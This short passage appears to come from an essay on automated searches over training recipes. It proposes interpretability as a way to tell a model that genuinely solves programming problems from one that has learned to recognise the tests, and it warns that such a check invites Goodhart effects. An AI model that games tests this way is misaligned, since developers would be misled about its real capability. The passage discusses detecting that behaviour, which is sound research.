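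Interpretability could be more valuable for checking what a search produces. Two recipes might produce models with the same programming score, even though one model solves the problems and the other has learned to recognize the tests. If researchers could see that difference inside the networks, the search could discard the second recipe. The check would need to work across thousands of candidates, and Goodhart's problem would arise as soon as the search used it to choose among them. Developers of closed models publish too little about their training for outsiders to judge how much they already use such methods.
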